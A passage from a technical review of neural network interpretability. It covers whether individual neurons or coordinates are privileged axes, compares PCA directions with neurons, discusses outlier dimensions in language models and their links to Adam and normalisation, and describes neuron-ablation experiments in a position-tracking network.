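A trained layer therefore works much better with its own axes than with random ones. This is stronger evidence than a count of concepts because it concerns what the network can do, but it doesn't show that single neurons have separate meanings. A rotation before ReLU can destroy information, as in the example with signals a and b, and that would reduce accuracy even if every feature were spread over many neurons.

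### Whether separately trained networks share axes

A layer may need suitable axes, but more than one set may be suitable. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting weights can show whether the task determines which set the network learns.

Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two such networks one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average correlation. They did this for ResNet20, a standard image classifier, and for versions up to 32 times wider. The average hardly changed with width and stayed far below 1. At all widths except the narrowest, it was higher for two untrained networks than for two trained ones. This is probably because a few simple properties, such as brightness, dominate the activations of untrained networks, so most pairs of neurons are somewhat correlated.

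Other researchers had found that they could average the parameters of two wide networks with little loss of accuracy after reordering one network's neurons to match the other's. They took this as a sign of shared axes. Brown and colleagues found that wider networks also lose less accuracy when averaged without reordering, even when a trained network is averaged with a random one. Successful averaging may therefore reflect resistance to noise more than agreement between neurons.

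Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, reach a more favourable conclusion with a closely related measure. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation between neuron i of one network and neuron j of another. Their score is

s = max over P of Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ,

where the entries of P are non-negative, each row adds up to one divided by the number of neurons in the first network, and each column to one divided by the number in the second. For networks of equal size, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. For unequal sizes, a neuron can divide its share among several partners.

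This restriction prevents wide networks from appearing similar to every other network. Suppose that X and Y have three neurons each and nothing in common, while Z has six neurons, copied from both. If each neuron in X and Y were matched to the most similar neuron in Z without the restriction, X and Y would each match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives X and Y each a score of 0.5 against Z.

Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network of a pair and recalculated the score. The match was best in the original axes and declined steadily with rotation, in both early and late layers. They found this for pairs of ResNet20 networks with different starting weights, for ResNet20 paired with VGG16, a different architecture, and for networks trained on different image sets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

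The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they use different baselines. Khosla and Williams compare the match with that of a rotated copy, while Brown and colleagues compare it with a perfect match and with untrained networks. The axes of trained networks can align more than chance would predict even when their neurons are far from identical.

A signal common to all neurons could also explain some of the decline. In an extreme case, one signal drives every neuron in both networks, so every correlation and the score are 1. After a random rotation, about half the axes fall when the signal rises, and the score drops to about zero, even though no neuron had a role of its own. Repeating the test with absolute correlations and with untrained networks would show how much of the decline comes from a common signal.

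Some of the agreement between networks may come from their early layers. When Brown and colleagues froze the first two blocks of one trained network inside a new one and trained the rest from scratch, the later neurons matched much better. This was true for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, and for vision transformers. High-loading neurons from one training run therefore can't be assumed to have counterparts in another unless the two networks share their early layers.

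### Moving the axes of the activation function

In most networks the activation function acts along the neuron axes, so it is hard to tell whether any alignment with those axes comes from the function or from the neurons themselves. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by applying tanh along axes that were mixtures of neurons. The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Bird trained them on handwritten digits or small photographs and examined the compressed layer.

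The method takes two axes and turns a pointer through a full circle in their plane. At each step, it records the share of activation vectors that lie within a set angle of the pointer, about 26 degrees in the main experiment. If activations cluster around the axes, the share rises whenever the pointer passes one. Bird repeated this for every pair of axes.

There was almost no pattern before training, but afterwards the peaks lined up with the axes of the activation function. In a network with 24 neurons in the compressed layer, some peaks contained about 90 per cent of the data, though in many planes the cone captured almost no data. For a network with 10 neurons, Bird compared three sets of axes. Random axes showed no pattern, the neuron axes showed one small bump that didn't repeat, and the axes of the activation function showed a clear signal.

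This is good evidence that the activation function caused the alignment, because nothing else in the experiment favoured particular axes. Bird kept the other choices neutral, including the initial weights and the optimiser. There was also no activation function between the encoder and the measured layer, so the limits of tanh couldn't force the vectors to align. Such choices matter in other networks too, since some residual-stream coordinates become unusually large even though no activation function acts on them separately.

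But the networks were very small, and clustering around an axis doesn't show what the axis means. Bird interpreted several axes in a larger network by comparing classes of photographs. One axis responded negatively to ships and aeroplanes and positively to frogs and horses, which Bird took as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. Bird picked these examples by hand and describes the interpretations as subjective. Several axes also responded almost identically, so even good alignment may not give one neuron per concept.

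### Principal directions against neurons

Random directions are a weak baseline for comparison with neurons. In the 2025 paper *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal directions and found the principal directions better on three measures.

One measure was how many principal directions or neurons it took to explain 80 per cent of the variance. In the first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, it took the first 42 principal directions or the 2,782 neurons with the highest variance. PCA was certain to need fewer, because it chooses directions that maximise variance. The count also puts neurons at a disadvantage because it includes only each neuron's own variance, not the variance it predicts in other neurons. If a single signal drove all 4,096 neurons equally,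 one principal direction would explain all the variance, but reaching 80 per cent would take 3,277 neurons, even though any one of them would predict all the others.

These two numbers do, however, limit how concentrated the loadings can be. If each of the 42 directions lay entirely on five neurons, together they would involve at most 210 neurons, and those neurons would hold at least 80 per cent of the variance. It takes 2,782 neurons to reach that share, so the leading directions must have nonzero loadings on at least that many neurons between them. A list of the top five neurons for each direction would therefore leave out much of what makes the directions useful.

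For the second measure, Dey and colleagues removed one direction after another, starting with the one with the most variance, and tested how well the network still recognised images. In most layers, removing principal directions reduced accuracy faster than removing neurons, so high-variance directions evidently matter to this network. But the first ten principal directions contain far more variance than the first ten neurons, so removing them is a bigger disturbance. A fairer test would remove equal amounts of variance. Removing a direction also changes every neuron with a nonzero loading on it, so the result doesn't show which of those neurons caused the drop in accuracy.

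For the third measure, 22 people saw two rows of images, one ordered along a direction and one shuffled, and had to pick the ordered row. On average they did better with principal directions than with neurons in every layer, especially in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. To illustrate a point on an axis, Dey and colleagues looked for image patches whose whole activation vector was close to that point. Moving along one neuron's axis usually changes the vector much less than moving along a leading principal direction, so the method may have made the order harder to see in the rows for neurons.

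Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, measured how interpretable directions are without relying on variance. For each direction, they took the five images that scored highest on it and calculated how similar those images looked, using a similarity measure they had checked against human judgements. By this measure, the most interpretable directions in a 256-neuron layer of an image classifier came from K-means, which sorts activation vectors into clusters. They were more interpretable than the individual neurons and the directions from PCA, independent component analysis and a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few of its many directions. The results were largely similar for three sets of recordings from visual areas of the brain.

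The comparison covers just one early layer, because the similarity measure agreed reasonably well with people only in the early layers. Its result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that either neurons or principal directions are the natural units. Newer evidence from language models is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that PCA did worse than most alternatives in recent tests of detecting concepts and steering a model's behaviour. PCA beat sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model handles something, but generally did worse than simple methods trained on labelled examples. The review attributes PCA's weaker results partly to the fact that principal directions must be perpendicular, while the features in a network may overlap.

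Szegedy and colleagues were partly right to doubt that neurons are the best units, but later work contradicts their claim that random directions are just as good.

### Testing for groups of neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute about the brain. Neurons in areas involved in decisions often respond to several things at once, such as a sound, a choice and a reward. Some researchers think these neurons form groups with distinct roles, while others think each neuron responds to its own random mixture of things.

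Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014), in *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, developed tests for this, including PAIRS (projection angle index of response similarity). PAIRS gives each neuron a vector of its loadings on all the retained components, rather than comparing all neurons' loadings on one component. Neurons with similar roles have loading vectors that point in similar directions.

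*Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* gives the steps in detail for 2,380 cells:

1. Record each cell's average response over time in each type of trial.
2. Reduce the responses with PCA, here to eight numbers per cell.
3. For each cell, find the k cells whose vectors point in the most similar directions, and average the angles to them.
4. Take the median of these averages over all cells, θ_data.
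5. Do the same for many sets of random Gaussian vectors, which gives θ_random.

The index is

PAIRS = (θ_random − θ_data) / θ_random.

An index near 0 means neighbours are no closer than in the random sets, and an index near 1 means every cell has near-duplicates. For example, if six neurons have loading vectors in a plane at 0, 2, 4, 90, 92 and 94 degrees, each has its nearest neighbour 2 degrees away. For six random vectors in a plane, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is about 23 degrees, so the index is (23 − 2)/23, or 0.91. The orbitofrontal cells had an index between 0.67 and 0.70 for every k from 2 to 39, so their nearest neighbours were about a third as far away as in the random sets.

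A component rotation turns all the loading vectors together and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so PAIRS does not require a choice between varimax and other criteria. A random rotation of the neuron coordinates replaces each loading vector with a mixture of all of them, and such mixtures are close to Gaussian. The random sets in PAIRS therefore resemble a rotated population, so PAIRS tests whether the neuron axes are special.

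The resemblance breaks down when the components have very different variances. Suppose the loadings are Gaussian and spread ten times as widely on the first component as on the second. Half of the loading vectors then lie within 6 degrees of the first component's axis, in either direction. Neighbours are close together even though there are no groups, so comparing them with vectors spread equally in all directions gives a positive index. This could explain some of the value of 0.67 to 0.70 if the eight components had unequal variances and the random vectors didn't. Elliptical PAIRS, or ePAIRS, corrects the problem by drawing the random vectors from a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real loading vectors. It tests whether neurons form groups beyond what the unequal variances produce.

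Raposo and colleagues recorded from the posterior parietal cortex of rats that made decisions based on sights and sounds. Task variables and patterns over time appeared to be randomly distributed across neurons, with no sign of categories. The population's activity occupied different dimensions during decisions than during movement. Raposo and colleagues concluded that one population can serve several purposes, depending on how other areas combine its activity. If that is right, the neurons with the largest loadings on a component would be arbitrary points on a continuum.

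Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, used ePAIRS and clustering and reached the opposite conclusion about rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in judging value. They found distinct groups of neurons, each with a response profile that matched one variable, such as confidence, in a model of the rats' choices. The two results may differ because they come from different brain areas. The tasks also differed, and neurons with different roles may respond alike in a task that varies only a few things, which can hide groups that a richer task would reveal.

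Later recordings mostly add evidence for groups in frontal areas. *Thalamus-driven functional populations in frontal cortex support decision-making* covers two datasets, of 9,626 and 10,420 neurons, from a frontal motor area in mice that felt an object with their whiskers and then licked left or right. It reports varied response profiles that recurred across both datasets. A repeated profile is more convincing than a cluster in a single dataset, since clustering methods divide almost any data into clusters.

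The exact number of groups is less certain. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports a small number of clusters in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex of rats choosing between gambles. Clustering by the timing of responses and clustering by responses to different trial types clearly agreed on only two of the groups. The number also need not be the same in every brain area. *Cell types implement multiple coding schemes in distinct prefrontal cortex areas* (Ceccarelli, Ferrucci and colleagues, 2025) describes coding schemes that differ between areas.

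Sometimes the dispute makes little difference to the conclusion. An earlier analysis of how two layers of mouse cortex divide the work of a decision assumed that each neuron encodes one variable. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis with a regression that let a neuron encode several variables, and the results supported the same account of the layers.

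Neurons can have the same loading vector because they receive the same input, so finding a group doesn't establish what it contributes to behaviour. Hirokawa and colleagues came closer to establishing function by identifying neurons in rats through their connections. Orbitofrontal neurons that project to the striatum, a deeper structure involved in selecting actions, carried a lasting, selective signal of the overall value of a choice. This shows where the signal goes, but only silencing or stimulating those neurons could show whether the rats' choices depend on it.

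## Why some residual-stream coordinates are unusually large

In many trained language models, a few residual-stream coordinates, known as outlier dimensions, hold values far larger than the rest. This is unexpected because the residual stream has no activation function of its own, and a network can often compute the same outputs with the whole stream rotated, so its coordinates should be no more important than any other directions. If an outlier dimension also varies a lot, the first principal direction can align with it, giving it a loading close to 1 and every other coordinate a loading close to 0. To interpret that loading, an analyst needs to know why the coordinate is so large.

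### Extreme values in a few coordinates

Tim Dettmers found that some coordinates in large transformers had values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 coordinates. They ran 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens through it and counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever exceeded 6. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions.

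If the axes weren't special, a large feature would spread over all 1280 coordinates, and each would typically receive about 1/√1280, or 3 per cent, of the feature's size. A feature of size 100 would then add about 3 to each coordinate, rather than 100 to one of them.

The cutoff of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also measured the kurtosis across coordinates, which should be about 3 if features lie in random directions. It was far above 3, and it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the activations. Although high kurtosis indicates special axes, a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule them out, because features with Gaussian activations could also produce it.

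### Ruling out normalisation and rounding

LayerNorm does not seem to cause the large coordinates, even though it subtracts the mean of the coordinates and gives each one its own gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for the whole stream and so works the same way in any rotated axes. The new model performed as well as the old one, and the tails of its activation distribution were, if anything, heavier.

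Rounding might also explain the large coordinates. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it. The rotation changed the test loss, which had been about 3.02, by much less than the loss varies between training runs with different random starting weights.

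Rounding could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, every layer used the same rotation, so the layers shared a set of axes that differed from the stream's. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models learned about as well as the original.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the axes the layers use |
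|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | Far above 3 (same axes) |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | About as high as in the ordinary model |
| Separate rotations | About 3 | Slightly raised, mostly in early layers |

The special axes are therefore the ones in which the layers compute, and the effect is strong only when many layers share them. The weights of public models are consistent with this. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 stands out in the attention output matrices of all 32 layers, and coordinate 2533 stands out in the query matrices of all 32.

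After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues suspected that the large coordinates come from Adam, the optimiser that most language models use to turn gradients into weight changes. They said they had not proved this and that another mechanism could be involved.

### How Adam treats coordinates separately

Adam changes each network weight by

−η m / (√v + ε),

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in its simplest form changes it by −η times the gradient.

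The direction of an Adam step depends on the choice of axes, while SGD takes the same step in any rotated axes. Suppose two network weights write to two different coordinates, and their gradient is (3, 0.1). SGD moves them almost entirely along the first axis. In Adam's first step, m/√v is the sign of the gradient, so up to the factor −η, the step is (1, 1). If we write the same weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.19, 2.05). Adam's step is again (1, 1) in the new axes, but this is (1.41, 0) in the original ones.

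The example shows how Adam can distinguish the coordinates from other directions. It doesn't explain why a few of them should become enormous.

### Training with other optimisers

If Adam is responsible, changing the optimiser should remove the outliers. *S2D* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison in which excess kurtosis rose quickly past 100 in models trained with Adam and stayed much lower in models trained with SGD. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of comparisons on GPT-2-style models with about 130 million parameters. It also introduces OrthoAdam, a variant of Adam that rotates each parameter matrix's gradient by a fixed random rotation specific to that matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back.

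| Optimiser | Mean kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 432 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without averaging the gradient) | 70.5 | 302 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the others, and the one with momentum ended with the best perplexity in the table, so poor training doesn't explain its low kurtosis. OrthoAdam is the cleaner comparison because it trained for as long as Adam and reached nearly the same perplexity. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and a change to attention together lowered the mean kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 on all tokens but the first, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

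The change to attention helps keep kurtosis low. Attention normally uses softmax, which forces the shares of attention that a token gives out to add up to 1. A head that finds nothing relevant must still attend to something, and it often picks the first token, the only one that every token can see. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head attend to almost nothing. Every model in the table has this change and a single-gain RMSNorm. Going back to ordinary softmax while keeping OrthoAdam raised kurtosis from 3 to 323. Giving each coordinate its own gain raised it to 381, and LayerNorm raised it to 188.

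Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimisers the primary cause of these large coordinates and treat first-token attention as a separate problem. Their results for a small Llama-style model fit this view less well. Away from the first token, the kurtosis of the model's activations was 170 with Adam and 169.5 with OrthoAdam. It fell to 6.9 only when they combined OrthoAdam with the new softmax.

He et al. instead attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalisation layers and optimisers that scale each parameter separately. Removing the learned gains didn't prevent outliers in their experiments, and the model without gains had the highest kurtosis of the designs they compared. Replacing the normalisation layers altogether greatly reduced kurtosis. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with normalisation, while the model without it peaked below 10 and reached the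 same loss. Their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so these values aren't comparable with those above.

They also tested SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in rotated axes chosen from the gradients. In a standard model with 125 million parameters, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. In their design without normalisation, kurtosis fell from 12.0 to 1.2. In a third design, which adds gates to attention, it fell only from 28.8 to 16.7. Raising ε, which makes Adam less adaptive, also reduced outliers, but it slowed training considerably in the 7-billion-parameter model.

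The optimiser clearly matters, but how much depends on the architecture, and it may matter less for some recent models. Moonshot, for example, trained its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2 with a version of an optimiser called Muon. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) explains that Muon adjusts its steps along the singular directions of a whole gradient matrix, whereas Adam adjusts them entry by entry. Rotating the matrix rotates Muon's step in the same way, so Muon itself doesn't favour individual coordinates. But developers typically still use Adam for embeddings and biases, and most models have a separate gain for each coordinate, so Muon-trained models could have outlier dimensions too.

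### Why a network might need large values

The experiments are easier to reconcile if an outlier's size and its alignment with a coordinate have different causes. Ordinary softmax and RMSNorm with a single gain work the same way however the residual stream is rotated, so they could lead a network to produce a very large vector but can't make it lie along a coordinate. Adam and separate gains for each coordinate can, because they act on coordinates one at a time.

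One exception is a model trained with OrthoAdam, ordinary softmax and a single gain. Its kurtosis was 323, even though OrthoAdam's axes are random. Most of this probably came from the first token, since kurtosis in a longer run of the same design was 446 on the first token and 20 on the others. Something besides Adam can apparently align the first token's large values with coordinates.

A large coordinate can be useful because it lets a network control the size of all the others after normalisation. Suppose a stream has 1,000 coordinates, all of size 1. Their root mean square is 1, so RMSNorm, which divides by it, leaves them unchanged. If one coordinate grows to 100, the root mean square rises to about 3.3, and RMSNorm shrinks the other 999 to about 0.3. Lowering the large coordinate makes the others larger again.

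*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) supports this explanation with training runs of a 24-billion-parameter model. In the ordinary design, outliers grew rapidly early in training and slowly declined as the learning rate fell. They never surged in a design whose normalisation could rescale its input through a gate. In a third design, which had a learned scaling factor for each coordinate, outliers appeared in the first tenth of training and then faded as a few of the scaling factors grew large. PCA on the activations would not find these large values, because they were now in the parameters.

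*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) traces outliers to softmax and describes them as scaling factors that adjust attention based on context. Giving the models explicit scaling factors removed the outliers and improved convergence. The exact cause is still uncertain. The training recipe in *μnit Scaling* (2025) eliminated outliers from the inputs of attention and MLP blocks in models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, but the paper does not identify the mechanism that normally produces them.

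### Outlier dimensions that favour frequent words

Some large coordinates also affect the output directly. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers gave each model 50,000 passages of 100 words and had it predict the next token. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its median activation was among the most extreme 1 per cent of all activations in the layer. Each model had between 4 and 38 of these, out of several thousand coordinates.

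These coordinates are large on most inputs. They differ from massive activations, which are even larger but occur only on particular tokens, mostly in the middle layers.

Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions to zero and measured how often each model still predicted the right token.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% |
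| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. Across the 50,000 test passages, the intact Pythia model predicted 7,504 different tokens, and it predicted 11,116 without its outlier dimensions. With only the outlier dimensions left, it predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the passages.

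These coordinates act almost like a constant added to the scores of common words. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the last layer's activations by that token's output weights and adding up the products. When Pythia predicted a common word, its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to the score as the other 5,084 coordinates together. When it predicted "States", the 36 still favoured "the" by about as much as usual, but the other coordinates more than offset this.

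This pattern held in five of the eight models. In OPT and Gemma, the outlier dimensions contributed almost nothing to the scores of the words they seemed to promote, so a large coordinate isn't necessarily important.

Pythia's training suggests that the network came to depend on these coordinates gradually. After 500 steps it had only one outlier dimension, yet it already predicted common words too often. After 4,000 steps it had 38, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. After 64,000 steps it had 21, and zeroing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points.

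An axis can be a by-product of training and still be used by the network. Models trained with rotations or with OrthoAdam had no outlier coordinates and performed as well as models that had them, so a network doesn't need to store this information along single axes. But if it does, deleting those coordinates can seriously harm its performance. A coordinate can have a large effect on the output even if it hardly responds to the input. Kaul and colleagues suggested that outlier coordinates correspond to no meaningful feature of the input, because the same ones appear whatever the text.

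PCA can miss such a coordinate if its value is large but nearly constant.

### How one coordinate captures the first direction

To capture the first principal direction, a coordinate has to vary. Take three coordinates with the covariance matrix

| | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 | Coordinate 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Coordinate 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coordinate 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

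Coordinate 1 is the outlier and has a correlation of only 0.1 with each of the others. Coordinates 2 and 3 share a signal and have a correlation of 0.8. The eigenvalues are 100.02, 1.78 and 0.20. The first direction is almost exactly coordinate 1, and the shared signal appears only in the second direction.

| Treatment | First principal direction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Centre only | (1.00, 0.01, 0.01) | 98% |
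| Centre and standardise | (0.17, 0.70, 0.70) | 61% |
| Delete coordinate 1 | (0.71, 0.71) on coordinates 2 and 3 | 90% |
| Subtract the first direction | (−0.01, 0.71, 0.71) | 90% |

All three remedies reveal the shared signal, but each has a drawback. Standardising makes the result depend on the choice of axes, and it inflates coordinates that hardly vary. Deleting the coordinate, or subtracting the first direction, removes whatever the network uses it for.

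Centring helps only if the outlier is roughly constant. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Its average square is about 2,500 before centring, so it dominates. Centring reduces the average square to 0.01, and the coordinate then contributes almost nothing. If the coordinate instead equals 1,000 on one token in every 128 and zero on the rest, its mean is only 7.8. Centring barely changes it and leaves an average square of about 7,750, so a single token per passage is enough to determine the first principal direction.

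### Measurements in language models

This happens in real models. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ran PCA on centred residual-stream activations from the middle layers of ten language models. The first direction accounted for between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance. They attribute this to massive activations, and in several models a single token position produced most of that variance. The table shows the first direction's share of the variance in passages of up to 128 tokens, before and after leaving out the first token and rerunning PCA.

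| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% |

Dropping the first token therefore works well for GPT-2 but doesn't help with Qwen. In Gemma, leaving out all special tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, reduced the first direction's share of the variance to 14.9 per cent. Llama normally receives a start marker too. When Delisle and Tan ran it without one, the first direction still held 91.3 per cent of the variance after they dropped the first token.

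The share also depends on passage length. In Pythia-160M, it was 87.6 per cent for passages of 128 tokens, 66.6 per cent for 512 and 33.0 per cent for 2,049, probably because extreme tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer passages. Two analysts studying the same layer could therefore get very different first directions just by splitting the text into passages of different lengths.

These figures are shares of variance, not loadings. But massive activations occur in only a few coordinates, so a direction they dominate should have large loadings on those coordinates and very small loadings elsewhere.

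The effect comes from training and is strongest in the middle of the network. In another measurement of Pythia-160M, the first direction held 5 per cent of the variance at the embedding, 93 per cent after the fourth of twelve layers, 64 per cent after the last layer and 6 per cent after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it held 4 to 5 per cent throughout. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, found a similar profile in eight other models. Their participation ratio measures how evenly variance is spread over principal directions, rather than how a direction is spread over coordinates. In every model, the ratio was lowest in the middle layers and rose again in the last layers.

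*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two principal directions explained 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there. Activations reached about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, in the final layers. Models like Llama-3-8B needed hundreds of directions at every depth. This seems to conflict with the 96.6 per cent that Delisle and Tan found for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, but their result without the first token suggests that the choice of tokens could explain the difference.

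A dominant first direction can also mislead analysts who use other methods. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B, and these explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance outside the first direction. They also ranked the learned directions in five models by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Depending on the model, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in an autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 directions chosen at random.

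Subtracting the first principal direction before training largely solved this problem. In a smaller test on Pythia-160M, the share of top directions with a match rose from 4 to 86 per cent, and subtracting up to 50 principal directions gave shares of between 74 and 90 per cent. Delisle and Tan added the first direction back before passing the reconstructed activations to the model, because the model uses that signal to control attention.

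## What happens when high-loading neurons are changed

A loading measures how much a neuron varies along a direction, but only changing the neuron can show whether the network's behaviour depends on it. Hawes and Nolan compared loadings with the effects of changing neurons in their recurrent network, which controls an agent looking for a reward on a virtual track. They could shift where the agent stopped by changing fewer than 2 per cent of the neurons if they chose them by measured effect, but needed larger groups if they chose them by loading.

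### A network that tracks its position

The track is 200 units long, with a reward zone from 95 to 105. At each timestep the agent either stops or moves forward at a random speed, which the network receives as an input. The agent earns a reward by stopping in the zone, and then has to travel to the end of the track to start another trial. On half the trials, an extra input switches on while the agent is in the zone. The other half are uncued, so the network has to estimate the agent's position by adding up its past speeds, which is called path integration.

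Four more layers turn the activity of the 512 recurrent ReLU neurons into a choice between stopping and going. Hawes and Nolan trained 54 designs from three random starts each, and about half of the networks learned the task. Their neuron-level results come mainly from one representative network.

The first two component scores trace a loop during a trial, and each part of the loop corresponds to a part of the track. The activity of neurons with high loadings on these components typically rises or falls steadily as the agent approaches the reward zone. They look like position neurons, so an analyst might well call them the mechanism without investigating further.

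To test whether the network uses the loop, Hawes and Nolan clamped the scores. At every timestep they converted the 512 activations into component scores, replaced the chosen scores with fixed values and converted back. Both the later layers and the next timestep received the altered activity. The agent didn't stop anywhere when they held the first two scores at values that normally occur far from the reward zone, and it stopped all along the track when they held those scores at values from just before or inside the zone. The first two directions therefore control stopping, but this doesn't show which neurons are responsible.

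### Choosing neurons by loading or by effect

Hawes and Nolan measured each neuron's influence with what they call a displacement score:

1. Run the network through full trials with a constant speed of 1, which removes random variation.
2. Set one neuron's output to the other recurrent neurons to zero, but leave its connections to the later layers intact.
3. Work out the probability of stopping at each position.
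4. Measure how far the peak of that probability has moved along the track.

They then silenced small groups of neurons in ordinary trials, or multiplied their outputs by factors such as 0.3 and 2.25. Changing four or eight neurons with high displacement scores was enough to shift the agent's stopping position predictably. Changing the neurons with the highest loadings on the second component could do this too, but it took more of them.

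In another comparison, Hawes and Nolan took the ten neurons with the highest loadings on the second component and silenced either the five with higher displacement scores or the five with lower ones. Neurons that contributed similarly to the leading components could have markedly different effects on behaviour.

Choosing by effect has a built-in advantage in the first comparison, because the displacement score and the test both measure a change in stopping. The comparison isn't completely circular, since the score comes from single neurons at a constant speed, while the test changes several neurons at once, whose effects may not add up, at varying speeds. A better comparison for the loadings would be a ranking that uses the network's weights but no measurements of stopping. The score can also miss important neurons. If silencing a neuron halved the probability of stopping everywhere, the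 peak would stay where it was and the neuron would score zero.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron can change its loading without changing the agent's behaviour, so the ranking by loading depends partly on the scales that training happened to produce. But Hawes and Nolan also ranked neurons by the correlation between their activity and the agent's location, which rescaling can't change. The neurons' influence on stopping didn't match that ranking either, so arbitrary scales can't fully explain the mismatch.

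### A small component that the network needs

The sixth principal component explains only 4.1 per cent of the variance, but clamping it to zero reduced performance on uncued trials by 93 per cent. During the clamp, the activity stayed on its usual loop and individual neurons stayed within their usual ranges, so the damage doesn't seem to have come from forcing the network into states it never normally reaches. When Hawes and Nolan instead increased all the recurrent weights by 10 per cent, the agent's reward fell to 12.8 per cent and the activity moved far from the loop.

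The third component mainly represents speed, and clamping it seemed to matter only when the speeds differed from those in training. A ranking by variance would put it above the sixth component, although the sixth mattered far more under the training conditions.

The network's connections may explain why small signals can be important. Hawes and Nolan used singular value decomposition to split the recurrent weight matrix into 512 simple parts, called modes. The two strongest modes largely produce the loop. A sudden change in speed caused an error in these two modes. The full network corrected the error on the next timestep, but a network with only the two strongest modes failed to correct it. In tests at half the usual speeds, removing the weaker modes' input to either of the two strongest quickly reduced the uncued reward to zero.

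A rough calculation shows how small such a correction could be. At a speed of 1, the agent takes 65 timesteps to get from position 30, where the track proper begins, to the reward zone. An uncorrected error of 0.1 units per timestep would add up to 6.5 units, enough for an agent aiming at the centre of the zone to miss it. The signal that prevents this might have to represent differences of only 0.1 units, while the location signal covers the whole track. It would then have far less variance than the location signal, even though the agent couldn't find the reward without it. The sixth component may or may not be part of this correction.

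### Why variance and influence differ

PCA describes the activation vector as its mean plus a sum of principal directions, each multiplied by its score:

h = h̄ + z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + ….

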